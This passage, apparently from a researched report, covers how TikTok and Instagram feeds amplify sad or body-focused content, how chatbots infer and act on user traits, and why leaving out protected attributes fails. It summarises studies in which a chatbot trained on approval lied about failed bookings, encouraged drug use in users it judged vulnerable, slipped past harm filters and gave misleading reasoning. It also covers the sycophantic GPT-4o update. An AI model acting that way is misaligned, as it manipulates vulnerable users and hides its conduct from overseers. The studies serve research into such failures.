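The shares are not directly comparable. The 93% comes from a single account. Some videos about mental health are helpful. In a sample of 540 videos from Amnesty's automated accounts, reviewers judged 62% of those with a mental health term in their description potentially harmful. They used a broad definition of harm, and nearly half the videos they judged potentially harmful showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticizing it.

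The hand-run accounts probably got faster results because a person can recognize a sad song or caption. Amnesty's automated accounts reacted only to words and hashtags in a video's description, and missed many relevant videos.

For its 2025 study, Amnesty also measured how the feed responds to a fixed viewing history. The team used new accounts to replay the first 150 to 393 videos from the history of one manually run account, playing each video for as long as the original account had. It then collected 201 recommendations per account without watching or skipping any, so that the collection would not influence the feed. When sad videos that the original account had watched closely made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the recommended videos were sad. When they made up 7.6% of the history, the share of sad recommendations was 16%.

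Amnesty concludes that TikTok multiplies the share of sad content, but TikTok may have amplified the original account's preference for sad videos less than the figures suggest. That account had skipped videos unrelated to sadness or mental health, so sad videos were a larger share of what it watched closely than of its whole history. The study also used only 12 automated accounts, and the response to videos about self-harm was weaker.

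### Telling TikTok how you feel

Jamie and colleagues tested whether what users say about themselves affects their feeds. On the first day, half the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "why do I feel so lonely and empty?", and half searched for help, such as "depression help". After that, the accounts signaled interest only by how long they watched. A language model identified videos about mental health, and the accounts either watched these for 25 extra seconds, skipped them in favor of other videos, or watched every video for six to eight seconds.

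All the accounts saw similar amounts of mental health content on the first day. Over the week, it made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched it longer, 16–20% for those that treated all videos alike and 11–13% for those that skipped it. The original search made little difference to these shares.

The search affected which mental health videos appeared. Among accounts that watched these videos longer, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those whose searches expressed distress got more potentially harmful ones. The paper's conclusion that TikTok treats the two searches as equivalent is therefore too strong, though potentially harmful videos reached both groups. The model's labels were also unreliable, with an F1 score of 64.5% for potentially harmful videos when compared with a human reviewer's labels. Because every account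 had made a search, the experiment can't show how much of the remaining 11–20% was due to the search.

### Scripted viewing

TikTok objected that the automated accounts in the Journal's experiment don't behave like real users, 9to5Mac reported. The objection is partly fair. In all these tests, the researchers decided in advance that the account would linger on sad videos, which is the signal the feed responds to. The tests measure the feed's response well, but they can't show how many teenagers linger on sad videos or whether a low mood makes them do so.

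People's other interests may make a large difference to their feeds. Some of Amnesty's 2023 accounts rewatched videos about pets, comedy or travel as well as mental health. Mental health videos made up less than 1% of these accounts' feeds in the United States and at most 1.4% in Kenya. Amnesty had given them three times as many general terms as mental health terms, and general videos are probably more plentiful. The Journal, by contrast, found that feeds narrowed quickly even for accounts with diverse interests.

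Amnesty says its sample was too small for statistical tests, so small differences between accounts mean little. For example, three of the five American accounts that rewatched only general videos saw more mental health content, at 2–4%, than the accounts with mixed interests. Results can also become outdated as TikTok changes its software. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and remained valid only for a short time.

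### Vulnerable people or lingering viewers

Radesky's word "profiled" suggests that Instagram's system has identified vulnerable teenagers. The system may instead show every user more of whatever they linger on, and vulnerable teenagers linger on different posts than others do.

The TikTok tests show that the second process is enough to fill a feed with sad videos, because the software running the test accounts had no mood to detect. Two results also suggest that TikTok responds more to viewing than to signs of distress. Searching for "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" is a very clear sign of distress, but it hardly affected the amount of mental health content. And halfway through Amnesty's 2023 study, some American accounts switched from rewatching mental health videos in general to rewatching only those with more extreme terms. Few such videos appeared, and the share of mental health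 videos in those accounts' feeds then fell.

Simple feedback could also produce a gap as large as the one on Instagram. Suppose body-focused posts make up 3.3% of a teenager's feed, and she watches them 20% longer than other posts. If the feed multiplies the odds of such a post by 1.2 after each session, the share reaches 10.9% after seven sessions. The share would keep rising in this simple model, but a real feed mixes in other topics. The same kind of feedback could explain why Meta shows scam ads to people who have clicked on similar ads.

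A feed may also respond to vulnerability itself. A girl who has never paused on a diet post may be shown one because users with similar histories paused on them. If her history includes breakup songs and scrolling at three in the morning, the system may be responding to her low mood through these proxies. Most test accounts have only one scripted habit, so they can't show whether this happens. Experiments with chatbots, described in the next section, show that a model can learn which users are easy to manipulate.

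The two explanations differ on what the feed will show two teenagers who have paused on the same posts for the same length of time, when only one of them feels bad about her body. If the feed only repeats what holds attention, both will get the same recommendations. If it detects vulnerability from other behavior, the unhappy teenager will get more body-focused posts. Meta had survey answers and viewing records, so it could have made this comparison and checked whether unhappy teenagers got more of these posts before they had paused on any. Outsiders could run a similar test with accounts that show other signs of low mood, such as late-night use, but skip every sad video.

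None of these comparisons would show whether the posts make teenagers feel worse. To find out, Meta would have to show less of this content to a random half of a group and then survey everyone again.

Body dissatisfaction can probably be predicted from Instagram's data, since the two groups of teenagers saw such different posts. Nothing in the study suggests that Meta set out to predict it to rank posts. The reason the groups saw different posts is unknown, and no published study has examined whether the model represents body dissatisfaction internally.

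If the feed repeats what holds attention, a company can limit how many sad or body-focused posts anyone sees in a row without knowing who is vulnerable. TikTok says it already keeps feeds from concentrating on topics such as weight loss, sadness and loneliness, but Amnesty found no sign of this in its 2025 tests. Such a limit requires software that can recognize these posts, which Meta largely lacked. Users can press TikTok's "Not Interested" button, but some complain that it does not stop such videos, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls.

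### Regulators and a trial in 2026

In early November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system treats repeated viewing of potentially triggering content as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more of it.

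The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess and reduce a risk, so it does not need to prove that the company identifies vulnerable users. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok had named some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but that the Commission found it had not analyzed them properly or set suitable safeguards. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok disputes the finding, which is not final and could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

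An earlier preliminary finding, in February, concerned features such as infinite scroll. TikTok called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Twenty-nine US states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it built its recommendation algorithms and other features to keep children on its apps for as long as possible. At the trial in August 2026, evidence emerged that a Meta lawyer had ordered the removal of some teen safety figures from an internal presentation in 2023. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, denied telling anyone to limit his access to such data (Loupia, *Instagram aurait caché à son patron des données sur la sécurité*, 2026). This testimony concerns what Meta's managers knew and doesn't explain how the feed selects posts. Meta settled that week for up to $18 billion (TechSpot,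 *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial*, 2026), so the trial ended without a verdict.

In 2022, a British coroner concluded that social media had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. About 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm. That share is far below the peaks in the TikTok tests and close to the 10.5% in Meta's study, although the categories differ.

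Under the American settlement, Instagram is letting teenagers turn off recommendations starting this December and see only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Researchers could compare the same teenager's feed with and without recommendations to see how many of the body-focused posts Instagram recommended and how many came from accounts the teenager chose to follow.

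## Chatbots trained on user approval

### Rewarding a chatbot with thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to get a thumbs-up from users. They invented the users and decided which ones were vulnerable, so they could distinguish a system that detects vulnerable people from one that repeats whatever holds attention, which the studies of TikTok and Instagram could not do.

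They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training that gave almost no harmful answers. They then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, whose situations another model had written in advance.
2. A language model plays each user and rates the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
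4. A training algorithm makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to do harm in all four kinds of conversation the team tested. It encouraged users who wanted approval for taking drugs, gambling or stealing. It told users it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed and they could not see the failure. It left out the dangers when users were unsure about trying something risky, and it agreed with even the most extreme political opinions users gave.

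### Finding the 2%

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. But many people talking about addiction or violence would prefer honest advice, so the team made most of the simulated users in these conversations reward good advice instead. The chatbot also received notes on each user, as if from earlier sessions. The notes on vulnerable users mentioned traits such as following suggestions without question, while the notes on other users suggested independence.

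Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. The team also tested a version trained with 10% vulnerable users, changing only the character traits in the notes about a user. When a man asked whether to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts, the chatbot urged him to take it if the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, but not if they described him as open to other ways of handling stress.

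Nobody had told the chatbot to look for gullible people, but the ratings made it worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a user is vulnerable, given the cues. If a harmful answer gains g points with a vulnerable user and loses l points with anyone else, it pays on average when

p · g > (1 − p) · l

If g and l are equal, p has to exceed 50%. When 2% of users are vulnerable, the odds that a given user is vulnerable start at 1 to 49, so the cues must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among other users. Notes that describe a user as gullible easily meet this requirement.

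Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious cues:

- In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. The team suspects that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.
- In another, there were no notes and the users' messages gave little away. The chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble when the conversation lasted two turns.
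- In a third, all users began identically, so only their later replies could reveal who was vulnerable. The chatbot gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

The color test shows that a cue can become a proxy even if it has no meaning of its own. But half the users in these three tests were vulnerable, rather than 2%. Nobody has tested faint cues with a small vulnerable group. By the arithmetic above, harmful answers in that case would often lose more approval than they gained.

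### What the safeguards did

The team tried to prevent the harmful behavior during training and to detect it afterward.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data | Little less harm, but better scores on safety tests |
| Discarding conversations that another model judged harmful | Often less harm, but no version worked best everywhere |
| Training against those conversations instead of discarding them | Some benefit, which did not add to that of a stricter filter |
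| Public tests for flattery and toxicity | Often no change from the original model, and none when 2% of users were vulnerable |
| Having another model check conversations like those used in training | Caught open encouragement, but could miss subtle steering |

With filtering, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model failed to flag much of this behavior, even though its instructions described hiding errors from users as deception. In the conversations about addiction and violence, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot learned from the remaining borderline ones to give harmful answers.

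Reading the chatbot's written reasoning didn't help much either. When the team had the chatbot reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Limits of the experiment

The users were language models following instructions, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took up a risky habit always had a good experience. Real people might punish such advice more often, or notice that the chatbot had lied when no ticket arrived. The team responds that its result matters if even a small share of real users reward harmful answers, which seems likely.

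The models were small, though the team got similar results with three others, the largest more than three times the size of the first. The feedback was also unusually strong because the main experiments rewarded only the user's rating, while companies normally combine approval with other objectives, such as accuracy and safety.

Within these limits, the experiment gives clear evidence of different treatment, because the team could change a user's traits and keep everything else the same. The team also designed the experiment so that vulnerability was predictable. They didn't examine the model's internal numbers, so the experiment can't show how the model represented vulnerability.

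### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

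OpenAI's checks failed much as the public tests had in the experiment. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive signals. It has since promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release.

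This is good evidence that approval can push a deployed chatbot toward harmful answers, but it doesn't show that the chatbot picked out vulnerable people. The company describes a general change in tone and doesn't compare groups of users. It says the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but a handful of cases can't show that the training was responsible.

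### Reading the user from internal activity

To adapt to people, a chatbot must pick up something about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for this information inside Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age group, gender, education or economic status, and trained probes to predict each attribute from the chat model's internal numbers.

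The team also trained a second set of probes on the model's internal state at the end of the user's message, and used them to push that state toward, for example, a rich or a poor user while the model wrote its answer. For each attribute, it asked the model 30 questions twice, pushing the state in opposite directions, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which kind of user.

When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the team set the user's economic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights.

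A later analysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), casts doubt on the probes' accuracy as evidence. Garg predicted the same attributes from the words and short letter sequences in the conversations, without a language model.

| Attribute | Accuracy of Chen and colleagues' probes | Accuracy of Garg's word counts | Always guessing the most common group | Questions on which the altered answers matched the attribute |
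|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% | 30 of 30 |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% | 28 of 30 |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% | 30 of 30 |
| Economic status | 97% | 96% | 33% | 29 of 30 |

The word counts do about as well as the probes because the conversations were written to display each attribute. Garg doesn't rule out that the model has a picture of the user, but concludes that the probes' accuracy can't establish it. The altered answers are better evidence, since word counts can't explain why changing the internal numbers changes what the chatbot writes. But the altered answers don't show that an ordinary conversation changes those numbers as much as the team did.

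Chen and colleagues also showed the probes' guesses to 19 people as they chatted. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. This is well below the accuracy on invented conversations, even though one of the tasks, asking for advice on a party outfit, invites clues about gender. Over the whole conversation, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

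The participants could change the system's guesses about them and see new answers. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. The system mistook one man for a woman, and he got suggestions for dresses.

### Newer models and real conversations

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, distinguish a user's actual attributes from the ones a model's answers assume. If someone asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. The team trained a second model to read such assumptions from the internal activations of two Llama 3.1 models.

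On real conversations, this reader identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the team asked the chat model directly. It matched the gender that the smaller chat model assumed in its answers 73% of the time. The internal numbers therefore predict how the chatbot will treat someone better than they predict who that person is. *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes another such reader that can also extract user attributes.

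*DAIQ* (2025) finds that models may assign a gender or race to the person asking a question even when the question contains no demographic cues. Its comparisons also suggest that these guesses can affect the answers.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) measured how answers vary with the person asking. They used 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a data set that also records each person's demographics. They placed each conversation before questions whose answers should not depend on the user's identity, such as whether a symptom requires a doctor, and compared the answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

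In some of the five subject areas, the answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men. Both models were more likely to give politically conservative answers to older users and liberal ones to younger users. They recommended lower starting salaries for nonwhite users than for white users with the same qualifications, and higher ones for women than for men.

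The average differences are small. The salary gaps by race and gender are in the hundreds of dollars. For the yes-or-no questions, the effects of race and gender are roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, and a shift of 0.1 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. For the medical and legal topics, the team also chose the questions on which the models were most uncertain, where a small influence has the most effect.

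The earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style. If older people had talked more about politics, for example, the model might have been responding to that topic without inferring anyone's age. The experiment shows that people in different groups get different answers, but not that the model first infers which group they belong to.

### Names and colleges on a résumé

Employers use language models to screen job applicants, who may never talk to the model themselves. The model can still make associations based on an applicant's name. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models associated names with particular cultures, especially Korean, Indian and Russian ones.

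Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview the person. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. The instruction worked in simple tests, where the four open models, whose internal numbers the researchers could examine, showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in their interview recommendations.

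The gaps grew when the researchers added details that a real employer might include. With a description of Meta's company culture, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before deciding, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version, because it rejected almost everyone.)

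Across the tests, the gaps consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by as much as 12 points. The researchers did not establish the cause. They suspected the diversity language in Meta's description, but the gaps were about as large without it.

In another test, they removed the names from the résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal white ones. The models again favored the candidates linked to the Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points. Removing names, a common way to prevent discrimination, would not have prevented this.

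A college can also indicate prestige and region, so the researchers checked whether race was involved. They used a separate set of invented cases to find a direction in the open models' internal numbers that separated Black from white people, and another for gender. They then removed the differences between candidates along these directions by moving everyone to the midpoint between the two groups. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a similar method on X's friend recommender, but moved everyone to zero. The change cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, including those caused by colleges. The models therefore seem to process a Black college partly through the same internal direction as other signs of race. Their scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

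The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's implied race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests left out parts of real hiring, such as detailed job descriptions. The tests are still good evidence of different treatment, because the résumés were otherwise identical. The evidence that the models represent sensitive attributes internally is also stronger than for Facebook or X, because researchers could change the models' internal numbers and see the decisions change.

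### How this differs from advertising

A chatbot trained on approval has much the same incentive as an ad system trained on clicks. The favorite-color test could equally describe an ad platform that has found a useful browsing signal.

A language model, however, starts with knowledge that an ad system has to collect. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. As Kearney and colleagues point out, information about the writer helps it do this, because people's language varies with their gender, race and origin. The training text also describes people, so the model can learn from an encyclopedia which colleges are historically Black.

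The hypothetical ad platform needed millions of users to get enough clicks from the few who showed all three signs of a criminal charge. A chatbot could connect a question about bail with a criminal charge in its first conversation. Having few members who use the service therefore protects a small group less when the service is a chatbot.

Knowledge from pretraining can also be wrong for the people who use the service. Clicks gradually correct an ad platform that misjudges its users, at least for the ads it shows, but a hiring model that rejects a good candidate normally gets no such correction. The hiring tests also had no equivalent of clicks, since nobody rewarded the models for choosing one race over another. The models must have treated races differently because of their earlier training, but the tests don't show which part of it was responsible.

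An ad platform chooses among ads that other people wrote, so an auditor can count who saw each one. A chatbot writes a new answer every time and can ask questions that reveal more about the user. A traveler told that there are no direct flights to Hawaii has no reason to suspect that someone else got a different answer.

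## Arguments for and against leaving the attribute out

Deleting names from résumés did not stop the hiring models from favoring candidates linked to Black colleges, and Facebook's audience tool reproduced the gender makeup of its source lists almost as closely without demographic inputs as with them. Many researchers conclude from such results that leaving the attribute out, known as "fairness through unawareness," fails. Others still defend the policy, and several of their arguments don't depend on whether it evens out results.

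### Reasons to leave it out

The main argument is equal treatment by rule, which legal scholars call *anti-classification*. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the rule as

d(x) = d(x′)

for any two people x and x′ who differ only in protected attributes, where d is the decision. A man and a woman with the same record get the same answer, whatever men and women do on average.

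The rule is also simple. A system obeys it if the attribute is not among its inputs, so an inspector only has to read the list of inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) criticizes the policy but credits it with "compelling simplicity". The alternatives require group statistics, a causal theory or a choice between definitions of fairness that can conflict.

A company that never asks about religion or illness can't leak the answers, sell them or use them against people. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) cites American insurance textbooks from the 1950s that stressed the importance of finding out applicants' race and ethnicity. Someone who knows this history may reasonably refuse to give a company such data, even for a fairness check.

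Leaving the attribute out also offers some legal safety. American courts automatically apply stricter scrutiny to government decisions that openly depend on race or gender. The US housing department proposed shielding housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close proxies, but it dropped that protection from the final rule.

Leaving the attribute out also works fairly well when people make the decisions. Prince and Schwarcz think that people seldom discriminate through proxies by accident, and that checking for obvious proxies such as zip code usually prevents such discrimination. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* also acknowledges that omitting the attribute reduces explicit bias.

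### What deletion does to the other inputs

When software learns from data, deleting one input changes the weight of the others. Suppose an insurer uses two facts to predict a customer's yearly claims in hundreds of euros. X is 1 if the customer drives at night and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 for men and 0 for women. The true average is 2X + 5A. Half the customers drive at night. Men make up 80% of the night drivers and 20% of the others, so the average of A is 0.6 higher when X is 1 than when X is 0.

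Because of the European ban on pricing by gender, the insurer deletes A and fits claims to X alone. Among customers with a given X, the average of A is 0.2 + 0.6X, and the average claim is therefore

2X + 5(0.2 + 0.6X) = 1 + 5X

The weight on night driving has risen from 2 to 5. Only 2 of the 5 is the cost of driving at night, and the other 3 (5 × 0.6) is a charge for probably being a man. This is the earlier identity for E[Y | X] applied to a weighted sum. Economists call this *omitted variable bias*.

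Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose a remedy in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The insurer fits the model with A included, which gives the correct weight of 2 for night driving. To set prices, it replaces each customer's A with the average for all customers, here 0.5, so everyone's price is 2X + 2.5.

| Customer | Share of customers | Average claims | Price with gender deleted | Pope and Sydnor's price |
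|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, day only | 40% | €0 | €100 | €250 |
| Woman, night | 10% | €200 | €600 | €450 |
| Man, day only | 10% | €500 | €100 | €250 |
| Man, night | 40% | €700 | €600 | €450 |

When an insurer leaves gender out of its pricing model, a woman who drives at night pays three times what she costs to insure, because most night drivers are men. Men pay €300 more than women on average. Pope and Sydnor's method reduces this gap to €120, all of it because more men drive at night.

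Women pay an average of €290 under the remedy, compared with €200 when the insurer only deletes gender. Women are cheaper to insure in this example, so a ban on pricing by gender makes them subsidize men. The proxy had undone part of that subsidy, and the remedy restores it.

The remedy also loses some accuracy. The typical error (the root of the average squared error) is €200 with gender deleted and €250 with Pope and Sydnor's method. But if a regulator banned night driving as well, everyone would pay €350 and the error would be €320. Pope and Sydnor also compare their method with an outright ban on the contentious inputs, and say it removes proxy effects while keeping more of the accuracy. The discrimination-free insurance prices of Lindholm and colleagues, described earlier, use the same idea.

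### Which inputs count as proxies

Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term *proxy discrimination* for effects like the extra 3. A neutral-looking practice must put a protected group at a disadvantage, and it must be useful at least partly because it does so. They imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. If the insurer added customers' genetic data to the model, group membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genes. Membership would still predict claims as well as before if the insurer added race instead, so the higher price isn't proxy discrimination by race under this definition, even though it falls mostly on Black customers.

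Definitions of a proxy differ on inputs that predict an outcome partly through their association with a group and partly on their own. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), the US Federal Reserve's definition covers only inputs that predict the outcome solely through that association. Adding gender to the model cuts the weight of night driving from 5 to 2, so night driving is a proxy for gender under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. It is not a proxy under the Federal Reserve's, because it still helps predict the outcome when gender is included.

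Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination by software is "virtually inevitable" when the law bars the software from using a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. If a company also deletes the obvious proxies, the software finds less obvious ones. Software without access to genetic tests or family history might use television habits, spending and location instead. In advertising, pregnancy is such a trait because it strongly predicts clicks on baby ads.

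The argument is weaker if permitted data measure the cause itself. An insurer that records how aggressively people drive may gain little from knowing their gender. Prince and Schwarcz accept that cheaper data can reduce this kind of stereotyping.

Barocas and Selbst (2016) point out in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that criteria that correctly sort applicants by how well they would do a job may also sort them by race or gender. An employer who keeps these criteria preserves the difference between groups, but dropping them makes hiring decisions less accurate. Barocas (2019) adds in the slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation has to be before it is worrisome.

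### When deletion works

In the insurance example, deletion added 5 × 0.6 to the weight on night driving. The addition disappears if either number is zero.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a company can safely remove the sensitive attribute if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known. They note the odd consequence that a model trained only on white men would, in theory, work for everybody.

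The 0.6 would be close to zero if the inputs were few and barely related to the attribute. If it were 0.02, the weight would rise only from 2 to 2.1. A short form with a few relevant questions might meet this condition, but a platform's log won't, because of redundant encoding. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) questions whether leaving the attribute out suits any field where credible surveys show barriers against the group and people can deduce the attribute from easily available data.

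Deleting the attribute can also help when the outcome in the training data is biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that American police and courts arrest and convict Black and white people at different rates for the same offenses, especially minor drug use. Suppose two equally large groups use drugs at the same rate, but police arrest 10% of one and 5% of the other. A model that knows the group will rate members of the first as twice as risky. A model with neither the group nor any proxy for it will give everyone a risk of 7.5%, which is fairer because their behavior is the same.

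### When deletion harms the group it should protect

Leaving out the attribute can also create a disadvantage that didn't exist before. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. People of a certain race also tend to like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car color without considering race will overcharge people of that race.

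A hypothetical example shows why including race helps. Two racial groups are the same size, and half the drivers in each are aggressive. Every aggressive driver has an accident, and no calm driver does. Drivers are scored on how much they like red, with one point for being aggressive and one for belonging to the group that likes red. An insurer that uses only this score predicts a 0% accident risk for a score of 0 and 100% for a score of 2. It predicts 50% for a score of 1, because those drivers are an even mix of calm drivers from the group that likes red and aggressive drivers from the other. Members of the group that likes red therefore get a prediction 50 percentage points higher than equally aggressive drivers from the other group. If the model includes race, it can subtract the extra point, and the insurer can set prices by aggression alone.

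Kusner and colleagues call a prediction *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols,

P(Ŷₐ = y | x, a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | x, a)

where Ŷₐ is the prediction for a person of group a, Ŷₐ′ is the prediction had the same person belonged to group a′, and x is what the insurer knows about the person. To check this, the insurer estimates background factors such as aggression from x and a, changes the group, and works out what the other inputs and the prediction would have been.

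Counterfactual fairness captures the complaint about the red cars well, but it requires a causal model that the data may be unable to confirm. If the insurer is wrong about why people buy red cars, it will make the wrong correction. Researchers also disagree about how much the definition differs from demographic parity, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) defends the distinction.

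Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending without considering gender. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and the gap was similar at other scores. A judge who detains everyone with a score of seven or more would therefore detain some women who are less likely to reoffend than some of the men released.

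Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved this in 2016 because accuracy also benefits defendants. A defender of leaving sex out can reply that a man then gets a worse score than a woman with the same record, only because he is a man. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the state should instead treat equally risky people equally. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, then under their formula the state should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. Among people with a COMPAS score of seven, this means detaining the men and releasing the women. Statistics can't determine which policy is fairer, because that depends on whether people deserve equal treatment for equal records or for equal risk.

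In a 2023 version of the same work, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue more broadly that rules limiting the influence of protected attributes typically lead to policies that are worse than an available alternative on every goal the decision maker has.

### Using the attribute only in training

As a compromise, engineers can use the attribute during training to make the model select both groups at similar rates, but leave the attribute out of the data the model uses to make each decision.

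In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) object to leaving the attribute out of a model's inputs. If the other inputs fully reveal the attribute, the model can reconstruct it and behave as it would have with the attribute itself. Engineers also have a reason to add inputs that predict only the attribute, because these make it easier to even out the rates between groups.

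If the inputs only partly reveal the attribute, a model trained to equalize outcomes between groups favors people who resemble typical members of the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had hired purely by work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women 5. They then trained a model on work experience and hair length to hire men and women at equal rates, which it did by favoring long hair. As a result, some short-haired women with over 12 years of experience were no longer hired, while some long-haired men with less experience now were.

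The team got a similar result with real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's program. To imitate past bias, it relabeled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The inputs predicted gender only weakly. When the team applied the method to half of the applicants, 43 people lost a place they would otherwise have had, including five women whose other data looked more typical of men.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how such a model reaches parity by favoring applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in subfields like machine learning. A woman who applies to study machine learning is then worse off because few women did so before her.

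Lipton and colleagues recommend setting a separate admission threshold for each group instead. This preserves the ranking within each group, and a university can apply it so that no woman loses her place. Without correction, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. Training with hidden gender raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with less than a 1% loss in accuracy. However, separate thresholds openly treat people differently by gender, which is a legal and political disadvantage.

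Meta's system for evening out ad delivery has a similar weakness because it adjusts bids using users' embeddings rather than their gender. A woman whose browsing resembles that of most men might get the adjustment meant for men. Pope and Sydnor's method also uses the attribute only in training, but it largely escapes the objection. It estimates each input's predictive value apart from the attribute and doesn't try to equalize the groups, so it has no built-in tendency to reward long hair.

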